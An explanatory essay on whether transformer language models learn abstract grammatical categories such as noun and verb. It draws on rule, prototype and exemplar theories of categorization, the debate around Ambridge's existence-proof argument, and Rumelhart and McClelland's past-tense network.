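# Do Transformer Language Models Learn Abstract Categories? What Their Behaviour and Their Missing Explicit Rules Can Show

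## What is an abstraction, and in what senses could a transformer have one?

A language model is a computer program that takes text and assigns a probability to each word that might come next. Almost all large language models today, including those behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are transformers, a kind of neural network introduced in 2017. Developers train these models on very large amounts of text without giving them a list of nouns or a rule that plural subjects take plural verbs. A trained model will still continue "the keys to the cabinet" with "are" rather than "is", although the nearest noun, "cabinet", is singular.

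An English speaker can get the verb right in a sentence nobody has uttered before. Linguists usually explain this by abstractions: the speaker has learned something about subjects and plurals in general, not just about particular words such as "keys". Researchers disagree about whether a transformer that does the same has learned anything comparable. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Understanding Language Abilities in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of research on the models' internals, still opens with the question of whether their success reflects linguistic abstraction or surface-level statistical patterns. Some of the disagreement is about facts, but a good deal of it arises because people use the word "abstraction" for different things.

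### How a transformer predicts words

Before a transformer can process a text, a program cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, give the example of "metaphysics", which GPT-4's tokenizer splits into "met", "aph" and "ysics". These pieces don't match the word's meaningful parts, so the model has to piece together even a unit as basic as the word.

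The model then replaces each token with an embedding, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers. The numbers are random when training starts. By the end, tokens that occur in similar surroundings have similar lists, so each embedding can be pictured as a point in a space where nearby points stand for words with similar uses. *Language Models as Models of Language* (Millière, 2024) gives two examples from word2vec, an older embedding program. Subtracting the embedding of "man" from that of "king" and adding that of "woman" gives a point whose nearest word is "queen". The step from "walk" to "walked" is also parallel to the step from "swim" to "swam".

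Word2vec had one fixed embedding for "bank", whether the bank belonged to a river or held money. A transformer starts from a fixed embedding too, but then revises it in the light of the surrounding words, through an operation called attention. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, begin with a simplified version, in which the new list of numbers for token i is a weighted sum of the lists for all tokens up to and including i:

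aᵢ = Σ αᵢⱼ xⱼ (summing over every j ≤ i)

Here xⱼ is the list for token j, and the weight αᵢⱼ determines how much token j contributes. To find the weights, the model multiplies xᵢ and xⱼ number by number and adds up the products, which gives a high score when the two lists are alike. It then rescales the scores to be positive and sum to one. In "The chicken didn't cross the road because it", the token "it" would draw heavily on "chicken" and "road", since "it" could refer to either.

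Before comparing two tokens, a real transformer multiplies their lists by tables of numbers learned in training, which determine what counts as alike. A set of these tables is called an attention head. Each layer has several heads, so one can link verbs to their subjects while another links pronouns to earlier nouns. A small network then transforms each token's list separately, and the result passes to the next layer. Models have from 12 to 96 or more of these layers. After the last layer, the model compares the final list with a stored list for each token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities.

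All the numbers that training adjusts, in both the embeddings and the tables, are the model's parameters (or, more loosely, its weights). Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in a later draft of the textbook, compare the main stage of training to a guessing game associated with Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. The model guesses the next token, and the training program checks the guess against the real text and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have made the right token more probable. Training repeats this billions of times. The procedure has no rule about nouns, but the words that follow "I saw a" are mostly nouns and adjectives and hardly ever verbs. Weights that sort words this way will therefore reduce the error, and training may arrive at them for that reason alone.

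GPT and most chatbots work from left to right, so each token can draw only on the tokens before it. BERT, a transformer from 2018 that features in several experiments on grammatical categories, fills in blanks instead. *BERT* (2018) explains that this training lets the model combine the context on both sides of a missing word. In the procedure Jurafsky and Martin describe, a program picks 15% of the tokens in a text, replaces most of them with a blank marker, swaps some for random words, and leaves a few unchanged. The model then has to recover the originals. In "I saw a ___ run", BERT can use "run" to fill in the blank, while a left-to-right model has to predict the missing word before it reaches "run". BERT is also very small by present standards, with about 100 million weights against 405 billion in the largest Llama 3 model, so a failure in BERT is weak evidence about a current chatbot.

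### Three ways to sort a new word

*Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2024) defines an abstraction as a generalised representation, such as "noun" or "subject", that goes beyond storing the input and makes generalisation possible. Slightly more broadly, an abstraction is a representation or regularity that covers many particular items and ignores some of the differences between them. A category is a class whose members a system treats alike in some respect. For example, English grammar allows both "dog" and "advice" to follow "the", though the two words have little in common in meaning.

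On this definition, the embedding of a single word is already an abstraction. It covers every occurrence of "dog" in the training text and drops most of the differences between them. Jones makes this point in *When does abstraction occur in semantic memory* about word2vec and similar models, which collapse all the contexts of a word into one representation. So a transformer certainly abstracts across the occurrences of a word. People argue about whether it also abstracts across words, so that "dog", "advice" and a word that wasn't in its training text have something in common because all three are nouns.

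Psychologists have three main accounts of how a learner might sort a new item into a category, all described in *An Eye-Tracking Study of Multiple Feature Value Category Structure Learning*. A learner who uses a rule checks whether the item meets a stated condition and ignores all other features. A learner who uses a prototype compares the item with an average or most typical member of each category. A learner who uses exemplars compares it with particular remembered members and keeps no summary of the category. *Categorization*, which deals with animals, illustrates the exemplar account with a hypothetical monkey that sees a large bird and has no general idea of an eagle, just "a Rolodex of eagles" to check it against.

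An example with invented figures illustrates the difference. Suppose a learner knows three nouns and three verbs. For ten occurrences of each word, the learner has counted how many came straight after "the" or "a" and how many came straight after "to".

| Word | After "the" or "a" | After "to" |
|---|---|---|
| dog | 8 | 0 |
| table | 9 | 0 |
| advice | 1 | 0 |
| *average noun* | *6* | *0* |
| eat | 0 | 6 |
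| bring | 0 | 5 |
| say | 0 | 4 |
| *average verb* | *0* | *5* |

Suppose a learner meets the invented word "blick" 7 times after an article and once after "to". The rule is that a word is a noun if at least half of its occurrences follow an article, and otherwise a verb, so "blick" is a noun. The prototype method gives the same answer. If we plot each word by its two counts, "blick" lies 1.4 units from the average noun and 8.1 from the average verb. The exemplar method also makes "blick" a noun, because the nearest remembered word is "dog", which is also 1.4 units away. Someone who saw only the answer could not tell which method had produced it.

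If the counts for "blick" are changed to 1 and 1, the rule now makes it a verb. So does the prototype method, because the average verb is 4.1 units away and the average noun 5.1. But the closest remembered word, at a distance of 1, is the noun "advice", so the exemplar method makes "blick" a noun. Averaging hides most of what makes "advice" an untypical noun, but an exemplar memory keeps it. With counts of 4 and 1, the prototype and exemplar methods both make "blick" a noun, because the average noun is closer than the average verb and the closest exemplar is again "advice". The rule still makes it a verb, since four is less than half and the rule makes no allowance for near misses. Most exemplar theories weigh all the stored items, not just the closest one, which would change some borderline cases but not the principle.

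Experimenters distinguish the methods in the same way, by finding items on which they give different answers. *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems* (2021) uses objects that vary in colour and shape. In a simple version, a learner is told that a red triangle is a "dax" and that a blue triangle has some other name, and then has to name a red circle. A learner who looks for a rule and one who compares exemplars will both choose "dax". If the training set also includes a blue circle with the same name as the blue triangle, the rule learner has more evidence that only colour matters and still chooses "dax". The exemplar learner now has no reason to prefer either name, because the red circle shares its colour with the red triangle and its shape with the blue circle. People typically follow the rule in this case.

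In other tasks they do not, and psychologists have no agreed answer about which method people use in general. Jones writes that research on categorisation has largely converged on exemplars. But *Successful generalization of conceptual knowledge after training to remember specific events* fitted both kinds of model to 71 people and found that the prototype model did best for 41 and the exemplar model for 14, even though the training had encouraged people to remember individual pictures. *Evidence for rule versus exemplar learning strategies as stable individual differences* suggests that the method depends partly on the person.

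*Rapid runtime learning by curating small datasets of high-quality items* describes theories between the two, in which a learner merges some exemplars and keeps others apart, so that a category has several local averages. Transformers also seem to fall between the two. Misra and Kim (2023) point out in *Abstraction via exemplars* that BERT's weights hold a compressed summary of the training text rather than the individual sentences or any stated category. But large models can also reproduce some passages of their training text word for word.

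How a system classifies depends on both where its embeddings lie and what operations it performs on them. Sikos and Padó's *Frame Identification as Categorization* builds an exemplar classifier and a prototype classifier on the same BERT embeddings, to sort verbs by the kind of situation they describe. Given "He got apples", the exemplar classifier finds the most similar stored sentence, which in the paper's illustration is "I got one recently", and labels the new sentence as being about buying. The prototype classifier, which worked better on this task, compares the embedding of "got" with the average embedding of all the buying verbs.

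### Four claims about a model and a category

If someone reports that a model treated "blick" as a noun in the sentence "I saw a blick", they could mean any of four things.

In the weakest sense, a transformer has an abstraction if it shows category-consistent behaviour, meaning that its outputs are the same as if it applied the category. For example, it gives a high probability to "blicks" after "and then I saw two" and a low one to "blicked" after "yesterday the". Such behaviour can have simpler causes. Mahowald and colleagues discuss the choice between "bark" and "barks" after "dogs in the neighborhood often". A model could pick the right form merely because "dogs" appears more often with "bark" than with "barks", without using grammatical number. An invented word like "blick" rules out that shortcut because it has no history of appearing with particular words, but other shortcuts remain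 possible.

A stronger claim is that the model has an encoded category, one that a researcher can read off its internal states, whether or not the model uses it. After a few layers, the list of numbers for "blick" might lie among those for known nouns, and a probe (a small classifier trained on familiar words) might label it a noun. Similarly, Misra and Kim found that as BERT learned an invented word from a sentence such as "I saw a wug run", the word's embedding moved towards those of familiar nouns. The type of model matters because a left-to-right model processes "blick" without seeing the next word, so it can't rule out "I saw a blick dog", where "blick" would be an adjective. BERT can also use the full stop after "blick".

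A model can encode a category without using it. The category is used if altering its encoding changes the model's outputs in the way the category predicts. Suppose a researcher shifts the numbers for "blick" away from the nouns and towards the verbs, and changes nothing else. If "two blicks" becomes less probable and "they blicked" more probable, the model's predictions did depend on the category information. If the alteration merely made every prediction worse, it would show only that the model used those numbers for something.

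The strongest claim is that the category is explicit, meaning that the system holds it as a separate symbol or stated rule and that its operations refer to this symbol. A hand-written grammar has categories of this kind. For example, its dictionary might label "blick" as N, and a rule might allow an article to combine with any word labelled N. The rule applies in the same way to every word with that label, whatever the word means and however common it is.

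These claims do not strictly imply one another. A model might encode the noun category and still handle nouns badly because it does not use what it encodes. A model might also use a category that is not explicit. The information that "blick" is a noun could be a direction in embedding space, spread over hundreds of numbers that also carry the word's meaning and frequency. No operation in the model would refer specifically to that direction, since the model applies the same multiplications and additions to every token. Moving the embedding of "blick" along that direction could still change the model's predictions as the grammar of nouns would lead us to expect.

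Categories can also be graded, with some members more central than others. Hill (2024), in *Why transformers are obviously good models of language*, compares embeddings to psychologist Eleanor Rosch's prototypes, for whom a robin is a better example of a bird than a penguin is. In Hill's view, the embedding gives a word's typical meaning and the layers above adapt it to the context. Millière contrasts this flexibility with an older approach to word meaning, in which a word either has a feature or lacks it, so that "bachelor" has the features human, male and unmarried. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) treats each dimension of an embedding as a measure of an item's affinity with a family of items that occur in similar contexts.

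Grammatical categories have atypical members, just as the category of birds includes penguins. "Advice" is a noun that takes neither "an" nor a plural ending, and "fun" has been becoming more like an adjective for some time ("a very fun evening"). If a model places "fun" halfway between nouns and adjectives, that may describe English accurately, and it would be odd to count it as proof that the model lacks either category.

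### What "has no abstractions" can mean

Someone who denies that transformers have abstractions might be making any of four claims, and evidence for one may not support another.

The denial may mean that grammatical categories are not built in. This is true of GPT and BERT, as a description of their architecture and training confirms, but it is a fact about the model before training. Millière and Buckner argue that many disputes about what neural networks can do depend on what they acquire during training, which the general features of an untrained model cannot settle. For example, *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs in weights* (2022) found that transformers generalised by rule from what they had learned in training and by similarity to exemplars from what was in the prompt, so their design did not determine which method they would use.

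The claim that a category is not learned is about the result of training, so only tests on trained models can support it. It must also specify the model and how much training it has had, because the claim might be true of a small network after a million sentences but false of the same network after a hundred million.

A category is not explicit if the system has no separate symbol for it. This may well be true of nouns in most transformers, but a model could still have learned the category and rely on it in every sentence. A chatbot asked about "I saw a blick" will readily call "blick" a noun, but this doesn't show whether the model's own predictions about "blick" depend on any such statement.

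Finally, "has no abstractions" sometimes means only that researchers looked for a category and did not detect it. The strength of this evidence depends on where they looked and what method they used. Someone who checks BERT's 768 numbers one at a time for one that is high for nouns and low for everything else could find none, even if a weighted combination of all 768 separated the nouns almost perfectly.

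## Why do theories of language learning care whether transformers abstract?

Children can say things they have never heard. A child who learns the invented word "blick" as the name of a toy can ask for two "blicks" without having heard the plural. Followers of the linguist Noam Chomsky explain this by abstract categories such as noun and verb, which they think children have very early and perhaps from birth. Constructivists think children piece grammar together from the sentences they hear. But many constructivists also describe the result as a set of abstract categories, so both camps have usually agreed that a competent speaker has them.

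One argument for this view is that a learner without categories would make mistakes. Suppose a learner hears "they must fish", "they eat fish" and "they eat rabbits", and groups words that appear in the same places. "Fish" and "rabbits" both follow "eat", so the learner may say "they must rabbits". The psychologist Steven Pinker used an example much like this in 1979. A learner who knows that "fish" can be a noun or a verb, and that "rabbits" here is a noun, will not make this mistake.

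People who argued this way could challenge their opponents to produce a system that learned grammar without categories or rules, and for a long time nobody had a convincing one. Ben Ambridge, a psychologist who studies how children learn language, says that large language models are that system. His commentary appeared in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* with the article it responds to, *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2026), which urges linguists to take the models seriously.

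### The case against stored abstractions

Ambridge reached this position in stages. *Against stored abstractions* (Ambridge, 2019) proposed that speakers store no separate grammatical categories, whether as rules or as prototypes. It argued that speakers work out new forms on the spot by analogy with many remembered exemplars, giving the most weight to those most similar to the new case. Ambridge called this a radical exemplar account and applied it to word meanings, word endings, sentence patterns and speech sounds.

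One argument against abstract categories is that nobody can draw their boundaries in the right place. English allows "John feared Bill" and "John frightened Bill" but not "John laughed Bill". John feels the fear in the first sentence and Bill feels it in the second, so a category that covers both verbs has to be very wide, which makes it hard to explain why "laugh" is excluded. A linguist can split the category into smaller ones but has to decide where to stop. Ambridge finds the same dilemma in word meanings, since a definition of "table" has to include pool tables and tables of data but exclude chairs.

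Ambridge also points to signs that people remember particular items. For example, they prefer new inflected forms that resemble existing ones. They also do better with subject-verb-object sentences that have "he" as the subject and "it" as the object, although a general rule would treat every subject and object alike. These findings are good evidence that speakers store exemplars, but weaker evidence that they store nothing else, because a learner could keep both the exemplars and a summary of them.

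### What the commentators replied

The journal *First Language* published the article with a set of commentaries. In *Syntax and the failure of analogical generalisation*, Adger gave one case where analogy predicts too much and another where it predicts too little.

The first is the sentence "Anson kept the picture in the shed", which can mean either that Anson used the shed to store the picture or that Anson held on to a picture that was in the shed. The question "Which shed did Anson keep the picture in?" has only the first meaning. But a learner who knows how "Jill liked the picture" relates to "Which picture did Jill like?" ought, by analogy, to find the question about the shed equally ambiguous. Adger's explanation is that in the second meaning "in the shed" is part of the noun phrase "the picture in the shed", and that this prevents the question from having that meaning. A similar structure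 rules out "Which shed did Anson keep the picture that was in?", though that question looks quite different on the surface.

In the second case, children hear phrases such as "my neighbour's cat's tail" but, according to Adger, never more than two possessors in a row. But adults accept "my neighbour's friend's mother's cat's tail", with no obvious limit on the number of possessors. Adger argues that analogy with shorter phrases would not force anyone to accept the longer ones. A speaker who knows that one noun phrase can contain another can keep adding possessors indefinitely.

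Both arguments assume that the learner compares sentences by their surface form, which is how Adger reads Ambridge's proposal. A learner who compared sentences by their underlying structure might get the right answers by analogy. But that structure would itself be an abstraction, and the learner would need some way to acquire it.

Other commentators appealed to experiments on syntactic priming, people's tendency to reuse a sentence structure they have just met. Someone who has read a passive sentence, for example, is more likely to describe the next picture with a passive. Messenger, Hardy and Coumel (2020), in *An exemplar model should be able to explain all syntactic priming phenomena*, point out that priming also occurs between languages, where the two sentences have no words in common, and in patients with amnesia. Rare structures prime more strongly than common ones. Repeating a word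 strengthens priming only for a short time, while the effect of the structure lasts. They conclude that an abstract level of sentence structure explains these findings more simply than a store of sentences does. I give more weight to the evidence from two languages than to the evidence from amnesia patients, who may retain traces of sentences that they cannot consciously recall.

*What does a radical exemplar view not predict?* adds that people find some categories much harder to learn than others from the same number of examples. It also asks Ambridge to specify what the account rules out. This is a fair request, because if the theorist can choose which features count towards similarity after seeing the results, analogy will explain almost any result.

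*Abstractions are good for brains and machines* (Schuler, Kodner and Caplan, 2020) draws on neuroscience and computing. It describes an experiment in which monkeys sorted pictures that changed gradually from cats into dogs. In one region of the brain, most neurons responded to particular pictures. In the prefrontal cortex, neurons responded alike to cats that looked very different, but differently to a cat and a dog that looked similar. So a brain can represent exemplars and categories at the same time, although sorting pictures is a very different task from learning nouns.

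Schuler and colleagues doubted that it was computationally feasible to compare a new sentence with so many stored details every time a person speaks. They regarded the exemplar programs that Ambridge cited as small demonstrations. The systems that worked at scale were deep neural networks such as BERT, which in their view succeed by compressing the training data and learning abstract classes. Ambridge later cited the same kind of network as proof that a learner can do without abstract categories.

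Mahowald, Kachergis and Frank asked whether neural networks count as exemplar models. A classic exemplar model stores each item, whereas a transformer keeps only its weights. The success of transformers is evidence for exemplar models only if transformers count as exemplar models, but then so would nearly any system that learns from examples, and the term would mean very little.

### Ambridge's change of mind

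Ambridge (2020), in *Abstractions made of exemplars*, accepted much of the criticism and called the choice between exemplars and abstractions something of a false dichotomy. In the revised account, speakers store the exemplars they hear, except those they fail to notice or forget. When they use language, they re-represent the stored exemplars at several levels of abstraction. Ambridge named BERT, GPT-3 and the older network ELMo as simulations of this process.

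Transformers re-represent a sentence at each layer, much as this account describes, but they have no complete store of past sentences to draw on. They are therefore poor illustrations of a speaker who keeps every exemplar.

Ambridge now accepted that learners form abstractions, but still held that traditional categories such as "determiner" (words like "the" and "a") are only human-readable approximations of the abstractions that people and networks form. This is a much smaller disagreement with the critics.

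### A model that rates sentences as people do

The next step was to test a model on a pattern that children have to learn. English speakers can say both "the ball rolled" and "someone rolled the ball". They can say "the man laughed" but not "someone laughed the man"; they have to say "someone made the man laugh". In *Large language models are better than theoretical linguists at theoretical linguistics*, Ambridge and Blything (2024) tested how well a language model predicts which verbs allow which construction.

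Linguists have several explanations of the pattern. Many theories put the information in a mental dictionary, where the entry for "roll" allows an object and the entry for "laugh" does not. The linguist Adele Goldberg proposes that learners notice what other speakers avoid. If they keep hearing "made the man laugh" where "laughed the man" would also have fit, they conclude that the shorter version is not English. Ambridge and Blything think this is one of the better accounts, but point out that it doesn't yield exact predictions until someone decides what to count. For example, it is unclear whether "she laughed him out of town" is a relevant use of "laugh" with an object.

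Ambridge and Blything used text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI has since withdrawn, for this task. The model rated sentences such as "Someone barked the dog" and "Someone made the dog bark" on a five-point scale. For each verb, they subtracted one rating from the other to find how strongly the model preferred one construction. This also removed any general tendency to give sentences with rare words lower ratings. The correlation between the model's preferences and those of 48 university students was r = 0.92, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 is none. Squaring this gives about 0.85, so the model's preferences account for roughly 85% of the variation between verbs in the students' preferences.

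Ambridge and Blything conclude that the model is itself a theory of how people learn and represent these verbs, and a better one than any that linguists have written down. In a footnote, Ambridge also calls a large language model an actual instance of an exemplar model of language acquisition, which the 2019 article had only sketched.

The correlation hardly supports calling the model an exemplar model. It is strong evidence that the model's ratings match people's ratings for these verbs, but a system could produce the same ratings in several ways. Ambridge and Blything's paper describes several much simpler programs that Ambridge had built earlier, whose predictions also correlated well with human judgements. Those programs had the relevant constructions and aspects of verb meaning built in, so a high correlation can't show whether a system works from exemplars or had abstractions from the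 start.

The method is another reason for caution. In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, their response to the commentators, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) note that a model may use an entirely different system to answer explicit questions about grammar than to produce ordinary text. They were discussing another test, but Ambridge and Blything also used explicit questions, asking their model how acceptable each sentence was. The high correlation may partly reflect what the model had learned from text about grammar.

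Ambridge and Blything also tested three invented verbs, which they defined as particular ways of laughing, falling and disappearing. They had to use a different GPT-3 model, davinci-002, and measured how predictable each sentence was under that model. The "made" version was more predictable for all three verbs, with scores between 75 and 76 out of 100. This is the right answer, but they included no invented verb that behaves like "roll". A model that favoured "made" with any unfamiliar verb would also have passed, and the nearly identical scores don't rule this out.

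Their description of the model also weakens the exemplar label. They write that it stores or otherwise represents each utterance and abstracts across utterances to improve its predictions, and that abstractions appear in its hidden layers. To show that it relied on exemplars, an experimenter would need verbs for which the most similar known verbs and the general class predict different ratings. Misra and Kim's experiment with invented words bears more directly on this question, as does a later challenge to the exemplar reading by Jian and Manning, who examined whether a model learns classes before individual words.

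### The existence proof

In the 2026 commentary, Ambridge relies less on the exemplar label and more on the mere fact that the models work. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A language model learns grammar.
2. It does so without abstract grammatical categories or rules.
3. So a learner can acquire grammar without abstract grammatical categories or rules.

Ambridge calls this an existence proof. It concerns what is possible, so it would not matter that a model reads far more text than a child hears, or that it has never seen the things it reads about. If the premises are true, grammar can be learned without abstract categories, so the fact that children learn grammar does not show that they must have such categories.

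The first premise is well supported for many patterns in English. Futrell and Mahowald's target article reports a test of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on sentences such as "The keys to the cabinet are on the table". GPT-2 gave the correct verb a higher probability than the incorrect one every time the subject was plural and 79% of the time when it was singular. People get about 85% right in a similar task. Results are worse for some other languages. In another commentary, Ármannsson, Nowenstein and Sigurðsson describe an Icelandic agreement pattern on which the best model they tested, as of 2024, scored 57%, while native speakers made almost no errors. But an existence proof needs only one success, so failures in Icelandic don't undermine an argument about English verbs.

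The argument depends on the second premise, which is much harder to establish than the first. Ambridge writes that the models do not start out with abstract rules and categories, "or even build them, except in the most distributed, emergent sense". The claim about how the models start out is uncontroversial. But Ambridge concedes a great deal with the exception, because a category that emerges in training and is spread over thousands of weights is still one the model has learned.

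If a transformer starts with no noun category and builds one of this kind, it would show that a learner can manage without innate categories, which matters a good deal to followers of Chomsky. But it would not count against constructivists who think that children gradually form a noun category from what they hear. Ambridge's commentary criticises these constructivists, and a transformer can support that criticism only if it lacks learned categories as well.

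Futrell and Mahowald agree with Ambridge that language models will disrupt research on children, but they reject the second premise as most readers would understand it. They describe the models' representations as abstract, and as general enough to carry over from one language to another. They cite experiments in which researchers changed a model's internal states and observed the effect on its output. They also cite Ahuja and colleagues, who trained models on English-like text in which the verb always stood next to its subject. The models still preferred "The key to the cabinets is on the table" to the version with "are", although they had never seen a subject and verb separated this way. Analogy with the surface of the training sentences does not easily explain this preference, since the noun nearest the verb, "cabinets", is plural.

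### Can a language model be a theory of human language?

Some linguists think the argument is irrelevant because nothing about a transformer bears on people. One version of this objection compares neural networks to the epicycles of ancient astronomy. Ptolemy described the movements of the planets with circles moving on other circles. An astronomer can match any path by adding more circles, so nobody could learn from the good fit how planets really move. If a neural network can likewise approximate any pattern, we learn nothing about English from its success with English. Futrell and Mahowald attribute this view to Chomsky, Moro, and Rawski and Baumont, among others.

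Futrell and Mahowald reply that being able to represent a pattern doesn't mean a network will tend to learn it. Kallini and colleagues, including both of them, trained GPT-2 models on English and on altered versions of English that no human community would speak. One version shuffled the words by a fixed rule, and another placed an agreement marker four tokens from the verb. The models learned real English faster than any of the altered versions. Later results are mixed. Ziv and colleagues, for instance, found that models often learn patterns unknown in human languages more readily than natural ones.

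The epicycle objection is a good reason not to infer from r = 0.92 that people and GPT-3 handle verbs in the same way. But it does little to weaken the existence proof, which is meant to show only that a system without certain ingredients can learn the pattern. If anything, a learner with no special bias towards language would be a better counterexample to the claim that such a bias is necessary.

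Other critics say that the models are useful tools but not theories. Katzir (2023), in *Why Large Language Models Are Poor Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition*, compares the idea that they explain human language to finding that a newly designed drone happens to solve a puzzle about how birds fly. Katzir argues that models and children generalize differently from the same amount of text. English speakers accept a phrase like "the person that Mary met and that John will talk to Ed about", in which both halves have a gap, but reject the version in which John talks to Ed "about his new idea", which fills one of the gaps. GPT-4 preferred the bad version in April 2023, and Katzir and colleagues had found in 2022 that four other models also failed on this pattern.

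Katzir also argues that models cannot separate what is grammatical from what is likely, or knowledge of a language from errors in using it. A person who misreads a complicated sentence can often get it right with more time, but GPT-3.5 did no better when Katzir told it to think longer. This example is weaker now, because many current models do improve when they do more computation before answering. Futrell and Mahowald partly agree about likelihood. GPT-2 gives the ungrammatical "Snails died the old" a probability of about 2⁻⁴⁹, but gives the grammatical "The ancient crustaceans expired" a probability about 64 times smaller, 2⁻⁵⁵, because its words are rarer. They reply that researchers can still detect grammatical knowledge by comparing sentences that differ only in grammar.

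According to Suzuki and Sugawara (2026) in *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics*, Kodner, Payne and Heinz object that a scientific theory should explain, not just predict accurately. Ambridge and Blything's answer is that a theory of something as complex as language need not be intuitive, and that in any case "we know exactly what the model is doing", because every detail is in the computer code.

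This answer confuses the program that trains a model with the trained model. The code specifies how to multiply the lists of numbers and adjust the weights. It would be the same whether or not the trained model ended up with a noun category, so reading it can't tell us whether the model has one. *surprisal is Not a Theory* (2026) makes the related argument that psychologists who use models to predict how people read should understand what a model's internal computations encode before they treat it as even a high-level description of language processing.

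Futrell and Mahowald also defend theories that people can understand. They borrow an example from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, in which aliens predict every human movement from the physics of atoms but miss the real fact that someone is going to a café because she wants coffee. Similarly, "grammatical subject" may describe a model usefully and accurately even if its weights implement the category in a messy way. Ambridge had called such categories mere approximations, but Futrell and Mahowald hold that a category can be approximate and still be real if it supports good predictions.

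Philip Resnik's commentary, *Are language models models?* (2026), sets the stricter standard that the parts of a scientific model should correspond to parts of the thing it represents. Resnik imagines two aliens who read nearly everything ever written and become excellent conversationalists within a year. Scientists may examine the aliens' brains freely, but Resnik questions why they should expect to find the same mechanisms as in ours. Sharks and dolphins, for example, face similar problems in catching prey, but sharks detect electric fields and dolphins use echoes.

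Futrell and Mahowald expect language models and people to be more similar than Resnik does, because a hard problem has few good solutions and different systems may converge on them. They point to artificial vision networks, which developed stages resembling those in primate brains. They add that dolphin scientists would learn a great deal from sharks whose brains they could examine. Possible convergence is a good reason to study language models, but it doesn't establish that their mechanisms match ours.

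Suzuki and Sugawara think that both sides ask for too much. They distinguish explaining how something could happen from explaining how it actually happens. A language model can provide the first kind of explanation without resembling a person. Millière had already suggested this for models whose training takes account of how children develop. Suzuki and Sugawara count Ambridge and Blything among those who mistake the first kind for the second.

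An actual explanation would also require the model to receive the same kind of input as people, predict their behaviour broadly, and correspond to processes in the brain. Suzuki and Sugawara conclude that current models fall short. For example, models predict less difficulty than people have with sentences that initially mislead them. A child hears fewer than 100 million words by about the age of 13, while a standard model trains on thousands of times as many. Researchers have trained models on 100 million words or fewer with good results, but many of the best trained on the same text hundreds of times.

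Suzuki and Sugawara's main example of a possible explanation comes from the economist Thomas Schelling. Schelling placed two kinds of counters on a grid and let each move according to a mild preference, such as wanting a third of its neighbours to be of its own kind. The grid still became segregated. This undermines the belief that segregation always requires strong prejudice, though it does not explain why any actual city is segregated.

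The comparison also shows a gap in Ambridge's existence proof. Schelling wrote the rule that moves the counters, so anyone can check that it contains no strong prejudice. The developers of a transformer wrote an architecture and a training procedure that contain no noun category, but they didn't write the weights that training produces. A transformer that learns grammar is therefore a counterexample to the claim that learners need built-in categories. To show that learners don't need categories at all, someone would also have to examine the trained model and find that it has none.

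## What follows from the absence of explicit abstractions in a transformer?

People who deny that transformers have abstractions tend to argue from the facts that developers put no grammatical categories into these models and that the models handle grammar well anyway. These facts are easier to check than whether a model has a noun category, which nobody can see just by looking through billions of weights.

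### Two arguments from absence

Argument A relies on what developers leave out:

1. Nobody writes grammatical categories into a transformer's architecture or its training objective.
2. So a trained transformer has no grammatical categories.

Argument B relies on the models' success, and is close to Ambridge's existence proof:

1. A transformer gets a good deal of grammar right.
2. It has no explicit grammatical categories.
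3. So its success does not depend on abstraction.

Neither conclusion follows as it stands. Argument A concludes that transformers do not learn categories because categories are not built in. This requires the further premise that training cannot give a model any category that its developers left out. That premise is implausible, because training gives models a great deal that nobody wrote into the code. For instance, models learn to connect Paris with France, though no developer programs them to.

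A defender of the argument could reply that the training text has many sentences about Paris and France but hardly any that call "dog" a noun. But sorting words by category helps a model predict the next word. Jian and Manning (2026), in *Humans and transformer LMs*, found that GPT-2 learned to separate verbs of giving from verbs of motion, although nobody had labelled either kind in its training text.

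Argument B goes wrong at a different point, in the step from the claim that categories are not explicit to the claim that the model does not use them. That step requires that a model can use only explicit categories, but a model can also use implicit ones, such as a direction in embedding space. Someone might instead defend the second premise by pointing out that researchers have searched for categories and not detected them. The argument would then need another premise, that the search would probably have succeeded if the categories existed.

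A more modest version of argument B works. If a model without explicit categories gets grammar right, then getting grammar right does not require them. That conclusion was controversial forty years ago, and the best-known case for it came from a network far simpler than a transformer.

### Regular behaviour without a stated rule

When Rumelhart and McClelland published *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs* (1986), many linguists and psychologists thought that speakers follow rules of grammar they cannot put into words. The paper called the most definite form of this idea the "explicit inaccessible rule view". On this view, the mind stores each rule as a proposition, but in a place or a code that only the language system can use. Rumelhart and McClelland proposed instead that a mechanism could behave as a rule describes without containing any statement of the rule. They gave the example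 of a honeycomb, where the forces between balls of wax pressing against each other produce a regular pattern, although the wax contains no description of it.

Rumelhart and McClelland tested the idea on the English past tense. Young children first get a few common verbs right, such as "went". Later they start to say "goed" and add "-ed" to invented verbs, which looks very much as if they have discovered a rule. Rumelhart and McClelland built a network whose input units stood for features of a verb's sound and whose output units stood for features of the sound of its past tense. Every input unit was connected to every output unit, and all the connections started at zero. The training program showed the network one verb at a time with its correct past tense. Wherever an output unit was wrong, the program slightly strengthened or weakened the connections leading to it.

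After training on more than 400 verbs, the network got over 90% of the sound features right on 86 new ones. The correct past tense was among its clear answers for 60 of the 72 regular verbs, and it correctly applied the different ending sounds in "walked", "played" and "wanted". It also produced "wept" for "weep" and "clung" for "cling", with "weeped" and "clinged" as competing answers. A few of its errors were very unlike a child's, such as "membled" for "mailed".

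This is good evidence for the modest version of argument B, and Rumelhart and McClelland did not claim much more. They declined to say that we can do without linguistic rules, because rules still describe quite closely what people do. They also thought that neither "one large rule" nor "a store of exemplars" quite described their network. The network uses the same connections for every verb, so similar verbs blend and reinforce each other. This produces a regularity that covers hundreds of verbs and ignores most of their differences, which makes it an abstraction even though the network has no separate symbol for it.

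The network also had some abstractions from the start. Its input units stood for features such as the roundedness of a vowel, which the modellers had borrowed from existing theories of speech, as Smolensky (1988) pointed out in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*. A transformer has no built-in grammatical features, so it is a better test of what a learner can pick up from examples alone.

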